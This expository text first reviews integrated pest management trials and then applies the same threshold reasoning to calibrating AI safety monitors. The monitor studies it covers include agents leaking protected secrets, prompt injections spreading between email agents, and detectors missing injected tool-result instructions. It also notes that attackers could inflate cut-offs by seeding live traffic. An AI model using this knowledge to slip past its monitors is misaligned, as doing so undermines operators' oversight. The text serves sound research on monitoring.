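Pecenka, Ingwell and colleagues (2021), in *IPM reduces insecticide applications by 95% while maintaining or enhancing crop yields*, tested a whole rule for watermelons, from scouting to harvest. At each of five research farms in Indiana, they took two maize fields about 5.6 km apart and randomly assigned one to conventional management and the other to integrated pest management. From 2018 to 2020, they grew a 0.2-hectare plot of watermelons in the middle of each field.

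The conventional watermelons received one insecticide in the soil at planting and four sprays on fixed dates. In the other plots, scouts checked 15 plants a week, and the researchers sprayed only if the scouts counted an average of at least five striped cucumber beetles per plant.

Over three years, the conventional plots received 77 insecticide applications and the threshold plots received four, a reduction of 95%. The threshold plots also yielded 26% more fruit by weight. Insects and other problems made 55 melons unmarketable in the threshold plots, compared with one in the conventional plots, but the loss was less than 5% of the potential yield.

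Pecenka and colleagues attribute the higher yield to wild bees. Watermelons need insects to carry pollen between flowers, and insects visited more than twice as many flowers per minute in the threshold plots. Across all plots, yields were higher where wild bees visited more often. But neither group of plots showed a clear relationship on its own, so the evidence that bees caused the whole difference is weaker than the evidence that yields differed.

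The extra melons were worth about $4,500 a hectare, while the saving on insecticide was only about $98. Lost pollination therefore belongs in the cost of treatment in the break-even formula. A threshold based only on the price of the insecticide could be far too low for a crop like this.

Watermelon is a favourable case, as Pecenka and colleagues acknowledge. It depends heavily on bees, and it can tolerate more cucumber beetles than related crops because it resists a bacterial disease the beetles spread. The trial also doesn't show how much the threshold contributed. Eleven of the 15 threshold crops received no insecticide, and a single spray was enough each time beetles exceeded the threshold. The trial had no plots that stayed unsprayed whatever the beetle count, so the researchers couldn't compare the rule with never spraying, which might have done just as well.

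The maize part of the trial compared conventional seed, which had an insecticide coating, with uncoated seed, so nobody used a threshold to decide on treatment. The coating made no significant difference to yield over four years. Rootworm damage increased in the uncoated maize in the fourth year, but the researchers had deliberately grown maize every year without the genetically engineered protection that most farmers use.

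#### When scheduled spraying produced more

*Economic injury levels for Asian citrus psyllid control in process oranges* compared unsprayed trees with trees sprayed monthly or at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.7 adult insects per tap of a branch. The trial took place in two commercial groves of mature trees where citrus greening was common. The table shows one grove's yield of soluble solids, mainly sugar, in kilograms per hectare.

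| Season | No spraying | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.2 | Monthly spraying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1,494 | 1,469 | 1,371 | 1,516 |
| 2011–12 | 1,433 | 1,524 | 1,464 | 1,817 |
| 2012–13 | 1,560 | 1,615 | 1,486 | 1,727 |
| 2013–14 | 1,710 | 1,618 | 1,779 | 2,015 |

In the second and fourth seasons, monthly spraying yielded 13% to 25% more than spraying at either threshold, and neither threshold did significantly better than no spraying. This may be partly because both thresholds were estimated from experience. Whether monthly spraying was also more profitable depends on the price of oranges and the cost of the extra sprays.

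The 2025 watermelon trial described earlier, in which the threshold plots produced fewer melons in one of two years, shows that counting all melons or only marketable ones can change which programme earns more. *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks* reports that the standard spray programme earned $6,151 a hectare from all melons, compared with $5,338 under the threshold. From marketable melons alone, the standard programme earned $5,005, compared with $5,299 under the threshold. Insecticide cost $298 a hectare under the standard programme and $44 under the threshold. After subtracting these costs, the standard programme earned about $560 a hectare more than the threshold programme from all melons, but about $550 less from marketable melons.

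#### Results across trials

*Reducing agricultural pollution*, a summary of evidence on farming practices, reports similar crop damage under threshold-based and scheduled spraying in four of five controlled trials, and similar yields in two of four. Counting trials this way doesn't account for how large the trials or their effects were, so it provides weaker evidence than a meta-analysis.

Crops can suffer more pest damage without producing a smaller harvest. Conservation Evidence's *Use pesticides only when pests or crop damage reach threshold levels* describes a tomato trial in Florida in 1984 and 1985. Armyworms damaged 1.7% to 3.4% of the fruit when spraying followed a threshold and 0.7% to 0.9% when it was weekly, but the number of marketable fruits was similar.

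For oilseed rape and cereals, the benefits may be too small to cover the cost of counting pests. *Use of insect pest thresholds in oilseed rape and cereals* (2023) found that thresholds reduced insecticide use by 42% in oilseed rape and 50% in cereals compared with usual practice, though the reduction in cereals was not statistically significant. Yields were slightly but not significantly lower. Farmers could recover the cost of monitoring only when labour was cheap, crop prices were low and insecticides were expensive. Low crop prices presumably help because they reduce the value of any lost yield.

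#### Why trials rarely settle the question of profit

A trial that finds no significant difference in yield may have missed one large enough to matter. Pecenka and colleagues calculated that the conventional watermelon insecticides would pay for themselves if they increased yield by 0.7%, and the maize seed coating if it increased yield by 3.3%. But the uncoated maize yielded 12% more than the coated maize, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A trial of this size therefore can't show whether a cheap insecticide pays for itself, unless the insecticide raises or lowers yield by a large amount.

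In 2019, the researchers ran a smaller, more closely controlled maize experiment with more repetition. The coated seed yielded 1.4% more, but the difference was not statistically significant and would not have covered the cost of the coating.

Comparisons between farms can cover more fields but are harder to interpret. *Advancements, Challenges, and Future Perspectives of Soybean-Integrated Pest Management* reports on 11 seasons in Paraná, Brazil. Farms that adopted integrated pest management made 53% fewer insecticide applications than farms that didn't, and their yields were 2.8% higher. The lower costs and higher yields were worth a combined 211 kg of soybeans per hectare. But the farmers chose whether to adopt the programme, so those who did may already have been more skilled or had fewer pests.

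The largest reported gains come from programmes that changed much more than just the spraying rule. Ensia (2015) describes a University of Essex study of 85 project sites in 24 African and Asian countries, where yields rose by an average of 41% and pesticide use fell by more than two-thirds after farmers adopted integrated pest management. These projects also used methods such as encouraging pests' natural enemies and diversifying crops, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from thresholds.

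### How many growers use thresholds

Adoption of thresholds varies widely between crops and regions. In the 1990s, *Survey of Integrated Pest Management Practices in Central Illinois* found that 34% of farmers used thresholds for insects and 9% used them for weeds. Lack of scouting only partly explains this low use, since 41% checked their fields weekly and another 35% checked at least two or three times a season.

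Practical help can lead more growers to use thresholds. In a three-year programme for onion growers in New York, reported by Newswise, advisers spent about 600 hours counting thrips, tiny insects that feed on the leaves, and sent growers weekly recommendations. The share of growers using the threshold rose from 57% to 82%. Growers made 12% to 50% fewer applications in their third year than in their first, and saved $148 an acre.

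The programme had no reported comparison group, so some of the reduction could reflect years with fewer thrips. The number of pests affects how much growers can save. In 2022, when thrips were scarce, *Managing insect and plant pathogen pests with organic and conventional pesticides* found that two sprays controlled them as well as six. The New York growers also had help with the counting, and might use the threshold less without it.

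Spraying less against one pest doesn't always reduce total insecticide use. NIAB's *Thresholds to behold* reports a sharp fall in the share of British oilseed rape crops that farmers sprayed in spring, when they treat pollen beetles and pod pests. But the average number of insecticide applications per crop stayed about the same, because farmers sprayed more in autumn and winter.

#### Why many growers don't use them

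Counting pests takes time, while many insecticides are cheap. Pecenka and colleagues cite an estimate that scouting a watermelon field costs $29 to $120 a season, and argue that the $98 a hectare saved on insecticide could cover this. At $120 a field, scouting a one-hectare field would cost more than it saved, but scouting a five-hectare field would cost only $24 a hectare. Growers who expect a yield increase of less than 1% to cover the cost of insecticide may also see little reason to risk an outbreak.

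Farmers sometimes have to decide whether to treat before there are any pests to count. More than 90% of US maize seed is coated with insecticide, and Pecenka and colleagues note that suppliers usually sell it that way by default. Planting uncoated seed also carries a risk, because soil pests are hard to sample and farmers often have no effective treatment once they find them.

Growers also have reason to doubt the thresholds. The Government of Alberta tells farmers in *Economic thresholds for insects attacking crops* that many thresholds are not based on research. A grower who loses part of a crop while waiting for pests to reach such a threshold may not trust it again.

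Growers describe their motives differently in surveys. In one cited by Pecenka and colleagues, growers ranked protecting the environment above saving money as a reason for using thresholds. In another, soybean farmers put convenience and less scouting near the bottom of their reasons for decisions about seed treatments. But people may give researchers the answers that reflect best on them. Lee and Hennessy also found that soybean farmers' spraying responded only weakly to actual pest pressure, which suggests that good intentions are not enough to make farmers match spraying to need.

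According to *Integrated pest management strategies for cabbage stem flea beetle*, thresholds are only guidance for growers in most European countries, with Switzerland an exception, even though a European Union directive requires member states to adopt integrated pest management strategies.

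## Setting the cut-off for an AI monitor

A grower can calculate an action threshold from the price of the crop and the cost of a spray. Operators of AI agents rarely have comparable figures for a leaked password or a deleted database, so researchers who study monitors usually start by deciding how many false alarms an operator could tolerate. They then set the cut-off at the level where harmless behaviour would produce that many.

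### What a monitor scores

A monitor can be a text classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which words tend to appear in bad cases. It can also be a probe, which combines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, into a score. A third option is a second language model that is given a transcript and answers a question about it.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tried all three on the same task. One AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent asks for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent eventually reveals the secret in some runs but not in others. Each run consists of many calls, each a single request to the model that ends in a reply or the use of a tool. The monitors score each call before the agent writes its reply.

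The probe multiplies each activation at the end of the input by a learned weight and adds up the results. The text classifier does much the same with words. The third monitor, Jev, is a commercial model that estimates the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Here the question was whether the agent's next reply would give away the secret. In test runs with the model Qwen3-32B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for the probe, 0.96 for the text classifier and 0.75 for Jev. The probe and the classifier were trained on labelled calls from similar runs and Jev was not, which explains most of the gap between Jev and the other two. The small difference between the probe and the classifier could be due to chance.

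Even the probe made a systematic diagnostic error. It mainly detects that a disclosure is coming, not whether the disclosure breaks a rule. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 98% of forbidden disclosures, but also at least 97% of those the operator had permitted. At other times it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones made soon after a request.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate on harmless data

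To set a cut-off with a false-alarm rate of 5%, researchers score a collection of harmless examples and choose the value that 5% of the scores exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. With 200 harmless prompts, ten should score above the cut-off. The method needs no bad examples, which helps when bad behaviour is rare, but it does not measure how much bad behaviour the monitor will miss.

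#### How many harmless examples

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the smallest sample of harmless cases needed to set a cut-off. Suppose an operator sets the cut-off at the highest score in the sample. This could be too low if the sample happened to contain no high scorers. If 5% of all harmless cases score above some value, the chance that none of n independent cases does is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. The operator therefore needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is no more than 1%. Inspectors use the same arithmetic to decide how many samples to take to be confident that a quarantine pest is absent.

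The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten cases. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that uses web software, had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% rate requires 29, so the procedure set no cut-off.

#### When real traffic is different

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Tehabsim and colleagues set cut-offs that flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of the real prompts, depending on the model it was monitoring.

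The same cut-off can flag different shares of two collections, even when both contain real conversations. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of one collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. Preparing the data differently can have a similar effect. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a monitor with a target of 5% flagged 14% of harmless messages in testing. The researchers had removed repeated material from the data they used to set the cut-off, but not from the test data.

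A cut-off can also become outdated when a developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off while barely changing the area under the ROC curve. Resetting the cut-off on harmless prompts, old or new, brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The paper warns against using live traffic because it contains an unknown share of attacks. If attacks became more common, their high scores would push the cut-off up, and an attacker could cause this deliberately.

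### Calls, runs and accounts

False alarms add up over the calls in a run, as they do over a grower's weekly checks. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per call, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 calls is 64% if flags are independent. Otherwise, the chance could be as low as 5%, if all the flags fall in the same few runs, or as high as 100% (5% times 20 calls).

Raghav measured this effect using a cut-off taken from development runs in which nobody asked for the secret. In those runs, 5% of calls exceeded the cut-off. In 51 test runs, the other agent kept asking for the secret but the first agent never leaked it. The probe flagged 5.5% of the calls in these runs, but it flagged at least one call in 30 of the runs (59%).

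The median refusing run had 23 scored calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of runs would have had at least one flag. This figure is rough because it treats every run as equally long. The actual share was lower because the 77 flagged calls were concentrated in 30 runs. Each call's input includes the conversation so far, so a run that looks suspicious at one call will often look suspicious at the next.

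If a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload. If the flag halts the agent, the operator needs a cut-off based on runs. To set one, the operator takes the highest call score in each harmless run and chooses the value that 5% of these maximums exceed. The table shows the probe's test results with each kind of cut-off.

| | Cut-off set per call | Cut-off set per run |
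|---|---|---|
| Refusing runs with at least one flag | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Leaking runs flagged by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Leaking calls flagged | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Flags in runs with requests that were real leaks | 31 of 129 (24%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The stricter cut-off spared nearly all the refusing runs but caught only 26% of the leaking ones. That estimate is very uncertain because there were only 38 leaking runs, and its 95% interval is 3% to 58%.

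Raghav chose the per-run cut-off on the test runs to show the trade-off, which an operator couldn't do in advance. A per-run cut-off set on the probe's training runs flagged 29% of refusing test runs instead of about 5%, probably because the probe had already learned the right answers for its training runs, so the harmless ones scored unusually low. An operator should therefore set the cut-off on harmless runs that were not used in training.

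The same problem arises with accounts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and flags are independent, an account with 200 harmless conversations has an 87% chance of at least one flag. Flags would probably cluster here too, since someone writing a crime novel might trigger the monitor every day while most users never do. An operator who suspends accounts would need to set the cut-off using data from harmless accounts, including some heavy users.

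### When bad conversations are rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 110.

This is Bayes' rule again, with a condition much rarer than most crop diseases. Catching every bad conversation would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1 in 100. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 33,000 independent harmless conversations, by the same calculation that gave 59 cases for a 5% rate.

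The figure also depends on the cut-off working as intended. If a 1% rate became 3.6% in real traffic, as happened with one of the monitors tested on two chat collections, only about 1 flag in 400 would be correct.

Test results can make a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because researchers include a much higher share of bad cases than an operator would normally see. In Raghav's test runs with requests for the secret, about one scored call in 48 leaked it, and 24% of the probe's flags were correct. If only one call in 10,000 leaked the secret and the probe's error rates stayed the same, about 1 flag in 670 would be correct.

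### What the area under the curve can hide

An operator uses only one of the cut-offs on the ROC curve, usually one with a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of harmless cases score higher than every bad case, and the other 90% score lower than every bad case. The area under the curve is high, at 0.9, but the monitor catches no bad cases at any cut-off with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

In one of Gao's tests, malicious instructions were hidden in the results of an agent's tool calls. A probe had an area under the curve of 0.92, but with a cut-off set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and treats the evidence as insufficient. In another test, a monitor with an area of 0.957 caught 64% of bad cases at the same false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that detectors with a high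 area could miss most attacks of a particular type, and they recommend reporting detection separately for each type.

The error rates at the cut-off can also be wrong without affecting the area under the curve. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) re-examines DonkeyRail, a public tool for catching malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. The tool scores how closely an agent's reply matches the records the agent has retrieved, since an instruction that copies itself should leave matching text.

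The false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 0.5 is the share of harmless examples that score 0.5 or more. DonkeyRail's code interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on the ROC curve instead of counting these examples. When Xiao counted the errors directly, the false-alarm rate changed in 19 of the 21 published configurations, and the sensitivity changed in the other two.

The straight-line estimate is most misleading when a classifier produces few distinct scores. One configuration was a rule with only two possible scores, so its false-alarm rate should jump as the cut-off passes one of them. The straight line gave a rate of 50% partway through the jump, but the true rate was 23 in 1,500, or 1.5%. For the main classifier, the correction was small, from 2.2% to 1.9%. Its area under the curve stayed at 0.998 because the area depends only on how the classifier ranks the examples, so checking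 the area alone would not have revealed the mistake.

Another weakness of that area was that the labels behind it recorded whether a reply contained a fixed phrase, not whether the instruction spread. Xiao tested spreading directly with a chain of three email agents. The first agent received a planted record containing an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. A reply counted as spreading the instruction if both later agents added seven to new ticket numbers.

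In tests with a model called GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attacks spread. At a cut-off of 0.5, DonkeyRail missed eight of the 19 and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary email. DonkeyRail flagged none of the 48 simple acknowledgements. Its area under the curve for separating replies that spread an attack from legitimate ones was only 0.64.

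Raising the cut-off did not solve the problem. Xiao raised it until the tool flagged none of another 192 legitimate replies. When the requests and records took new forms, the tool still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 attacks.

### Accumulating evidence during a run

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the total risk of a false alarm over a run by treating the monitor's signals as a series of bets. The method was meant to stop coding agents that were going to fail anyway, saving the cost of finishing the run.

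The monitor checks simple conditions at each step, such as whether the agent has repeated an action or a tool has reported an error. It fires when any of several combinations of these conditions is met. It can fire on more than half of the steps in a run that ends well, so firing alone is not a reason to stop the run.

#### How the bets work

In the training data, Chen and colleagues looked at the running share of steps on which the monitor had fired, from step 50 to step 500. In about 90% of successful runs this share never rose above 68%, and in about 40% of failing runs it never fell below 88%. They took the midpoint, 78%, as the reference rate. The rule then works as follows:

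1. Start each run with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. If the monitor fires, multiply the wealth by e^λ / (1 − p + p × e^λ), where p is the reference rate and λ sets the size of the bet.
3. If it does not fire, multiply the wealth by 1 / (1 − p + p × e^λ).
4. From step 50 onwards, stop the agent if the wealth is at least 1/α, where α is a chosen error rate.

The paper sets α to 1%, so the agent stops when the wealth reaches 100. With λ at about 0.328, the wealth rises by 6.5% when the monitor fires and falls by 23% when it doesn't. If the monitor fires 78% of the time, these changes balance and the expected wealth stays at 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. Likewise, at that firing rate the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever stopping, however many checks there are.

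Stopping a failing agent takes time. The table shows roughly how many steps the rule needs if the monitor fires at a steady rate.

| Share of steps on which the monitor fires | Steps before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 100% | 73 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 85% | 322 |
| 78% | Usually never |

The wealth equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test comparing firing rates of 83% and 78%. Unlike Wald's test, the rule has no lower limit at which it clears a run and stops checking. It also gives old evidence full weight. If the monitor fired on only half of the first 100 steps and the agent then got stuck, the monitor would have to fire on 231 steps in a row before the rule stopped the agent. A cumulative-sum chart would react sooner, but it would not keep the same limit on false alarms over the whole run.

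#### The guarantee and its assumptions

The simplest form of the guarantee applies to a fixed monitor. Suppose that in all but a share ε of harmless runs, the monitor's average chance of firing, given what has happened so far, stays at or below the reference rate. Then the chance of stopping a harmless run is at most α + ε. The steps don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's steps rarely are.

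The full guarantee also covers a monitor that has learned its rules from past runs, but it needs two further assumptions. New runs must resemble past runs with the same outcome closely enough that swapping them would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails if the tasks change or a developer updates the agent. Learning must also be stable, so that replacing some training runs rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much. The resulting limit on false interventions holds only with a chosen level of confidence. In one example from Chen and colleagues, errors from learning contribute 2%, so an α of 1% gives a limit of 3% and an α of 5% gives a limit of 7%.

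#### Results on coding tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 300 software-repair tasks, using 180 to train the monitor and 120 to evaluate it. The agent used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, and succeeded on 22 of the 120. The rule stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. It saved 34% of the tokens, the units of text that determine most of the cost of a run. Of the runs that continued to the end, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs without the rule.

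About 91% of the stopped runs were failing, but because most runs failed, stopping runs at random would have given a figure of 82%. The saving in tokens is the more useful result. If the agent usually succeeded, a monitor with the same error rates would stop many more good runs than bad ones.

The experiment is too small to test the guarantee. With 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The guarantee is also weak because the training data included only 34 successful runs. At 90% confidence, the simplified formula gives a limit of at least 34%, even if learning is perfectly stable, and the risk from betting adds to that. An operator who wanted a useful guarantee would need many more successful runs in the training data.

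### Labels made by model judges

Researchers can measure a monitor's errors only if they know which runs were bad. Reading thousands of transcripts takes too long, so they often use a language model as a judge to label them, but the judge also makes diagnostic errors.

Studies usually compare judges with people using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

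A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Agreement tends to be highest when the judge answers narrow questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge used grading notes to check whether an agent had met individual subgoals, and kappa was between 0.84 and 0.92. The study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which would have raised these figures. For the broader question of whether text was unsafe, *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers.

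A judge's average agreement with humans can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but for individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

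People also disagree with one another, and a better judge can't fix a label that people apply inconsistently. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between pairs of people, so replacing the judge with another person would have improved agreement only slightly. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people agreed well on whether a reply was a refusal (kappa 0.85) but poorly on whether it had a sound psychological basis (kappa 0.20).

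#### Rare violations

Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a judge and a person each label 10 of 1,000 runs as violations but never choose the same run. They agree on 980 runs, or 98%, yet kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that one judge of coding agents had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for interference with the agent's computing environment. The paper attributes the study's negative values largely to the rarity of those violations, which makes kappa very sensitive to a few disagreements. This rarity is a reason to collect more examples of violations before trusting the judge, because high raw agreement doesn't show that it can recognise one.

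#### How a judge's errors can distort a result

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives full counts, which are more informative than kappa. It tested whether agents give less safe replies when they have a memory of earlier tasks. A person checked the judge, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply from an agent with memory and one from an agent without.

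| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe replies the judge missed | 4 | 2 |
| Safe replies the judge called unsafe | 35 (4.5%) | 112 (16.5%) |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 87% |

The judge missed almost no unsafe replies but raised many false alarms, especially when the agent had a memory. Memory increased the share of unsafe replies by 11 percentage points according to the person's labels, but by 20 according to the judge's.

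Like an imperfect laboratory test, the judge would also make a good monitor look poor. If scored against the judge's labels, a monitor that matched the person's labels perfectly would appear to catch only 61% of unsafe replies from agents with memory. An operator who lowered the cut-off to catch the rest would only add false alarms. A monitor built on the same model as the judge might share the judge's mistakes and so look better than it is.

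The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a judge's estimate of the overall share of unsafe replies, but only with error rates measured on the same kind of replies. Applying the error rates measured on replies without memory to replies with memory would give an estimate of 32% unsafe, while the person found 21%. Researchers who rely on a judge therefore need people to check a sample from each condition they compare.

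Some studies avoid judges by defining bad behaviour so that a program can detect it. Raghav searched each output for the exact secret, and Xiao checked whether later agents did the sum. These labels are reliable but narrow, since an exact search would miss a secret that the agent had reworded or encoded. They can also count harmless acts as bad. In two of Raghav's runs, the search counted a leak when the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file, which the operator's rule allowed.

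## Acting on a flag

A grower usually chooses between spraying and not spraying, but the operator of an AI system has more options when a monitor raises a flag. The table lists six, roughly in order of the harm they do if the flag is false.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Log the flag | Storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Send it to a human reviewer | A few minutes of the reviewer's time |
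| Block one reply | A user gets no answer to a harmless question |
| Stop a run | The agent loses work, and someone has to restart it |
| Suspend an account | A customer loses access |
| Pause a deployment | Every user loses access |

### Why each response needs its own cut-off

A farmer should spray when the probability that a field needs treatment exceeds the relative treatment cost. The same rule applies to each response in the table, but the thresholds differ so much that a score high enough to justify a review may be far too low to justify a suspension.

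Suppose a harmful run does $1,000 of damage if nobody intervenes. Stopping it immediately prevents all of the damage, but stopping a harmless run wastes $100 of work. A review costs $5 and always gives the right answer, but half of the damage happens before the reviewer can stop the run. If p is the probability that the run is harmful, the average costs are:

| Response | Average cost in dollars |
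|---|---|
| Log only | 1,000p |
| Review | 5 + 500p |
| Stop immediately | 100(1 − p) |

Logging has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1%, review when p is between 1% and about 16%, and stopping when p is higher. An operator with no reviewers should stop runs when p is above about 9%, so having a milder response available raises the threshold for stopping. If reviewers were fast enough to prevent all the damage, the operator should stop a run without review only when p is above 95%.

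These figures are probabilities, and the operator still has to find out which scores correspond to them. Some cut-offs apply to a single reply, others to a whole run or to everything an account has done. An operator would normally want a confirmed incident, not just a high score, before ordering a pause, because this affects all users.

### Monitors that cost more than doing nothing

A spraying rule with reasonable error rates can still cost more than never spraying. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in robot monitors. They studied two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The monitors checked for signs that a task attempt was failing. The simplest counted the steps since the arm last moved appreciably.

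#### Replaying the same moment

In a simulation, researchers can see how the same attempt turns out with and without an intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulator and the control model every eight or ten steps. They then restored each saved state and ran it forward at least four times for each of two responses, with small random disturbances. The arm either carried on or first followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, let go of anything it was holding and drew back.

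The experiment produced 128,340 branches from 1,562 original attempts. The researchers checked the method by replaying 3,000 saved states under the original conditions, and the arm's movements matched the recording every time.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 attempts on the harder set of tasks. In 14 of them, the arm at some point had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. The count rose to 33 when it used the recovery routine instead. But when the researchers weakened the model by adding noise to its actions, the same routine did harm. In the noisiest condition, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. Whether a flag comes in time therefore depends on how the operator responds to it.

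#### What a false alarm costs

The researchers also calculated the burden of stopping an attempt at each flag, resetting the scene and starting again. They measured this burden in resets and assumed that the time for a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset.

A failing attempt needs a reset anyway when it runs out of time, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. With OpenVLA-OFT, the simplest monitor flagged failing attempts at step 133 of 220 on average, so each correct flag saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it led to an unnecessary reset and a new attempt that might fail. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct flags.

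The monitor caught about 0.14 failures for every successful attempt. The false-alarm rate at which it would break even is

(failures caught per success × saving per failure caught) / cost per false alarm

or 0.14 × 0.09 / 1.24, which is about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. The researchers had chosen cut-offs that aimed for 5%, a common target, so no detector could have paid for itself at that rate.

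#### Sixty-one passes and no savings

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five standard measures of detection and timing, including three versions of the area under the ROC curve. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases. But when the researchers counted the downsides of acting on the flags, none of the 15 combinations did better than never intervening. Many of these comparisons share data, so they are not independent tests.

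Five of the 15 beat a rule that raised the same number of alarms at random. But a monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed also beat that rule, so beating random alarms proves little. A timer that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT attempt at step 168 cost less than the simplest monitor.

The standard measures were misleading partly because every failed attempt in the study failed by running out of time. Failed attempts were therefore always the longest, and elapsed time alone separated them perfectly from the successful ones. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each attempt, the simplest monitor's area under the curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

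Choosing cut-offs to minimise cost didn't make the monitors useful. In five of eight cases, the cut-off with the lowest cost on the validation data was so high that the monitor raised no alarms in the test.

Monitors did better where failures were more common. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, using one type of monitor led to lower losses than never intervening in three of six tests, and the largest reduction came where 34% of attempts failed.

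The result also depends on how much harm a failure does. In this study a failing robot only wastes time, while an AI agent might delete a database. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping at the flag prevented that damage, the simplest monitor's break-even false-alarm rate with OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1% to about 11%. The monitor would then be worth using despite its 7.25% false-alarm rate. The researchers chose the penalties for failures and resets instead of measuring them on real robots, so the finding of no savings applies when the penalty is small for failures and large for resets.

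Studies of language-model agents also suggest that predicting a failure does not guarantee that intervening will help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues, who found that interventions can rescue failing runs but also disrupt successful ones.

### How often a flag has to be right

Making a model doubt its last step is a milder response than stopping it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tried this with four small open models that solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. The models' stated confidence was useless as a monitor because it still averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step, so the flag would have to come from another source.

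Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had located the wrong steps, and its locations matched Theron's own reading in 28 of 30 solutions. Models reached the right answer more often after 10% than after 95%. But when Theron inserted 10% after a correct step, the models often abandoned sound reasoning.

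The response helps overall only if enough of the flags are correct. The break-even precision, which is the lowest predictive value at which acting pays, is

loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

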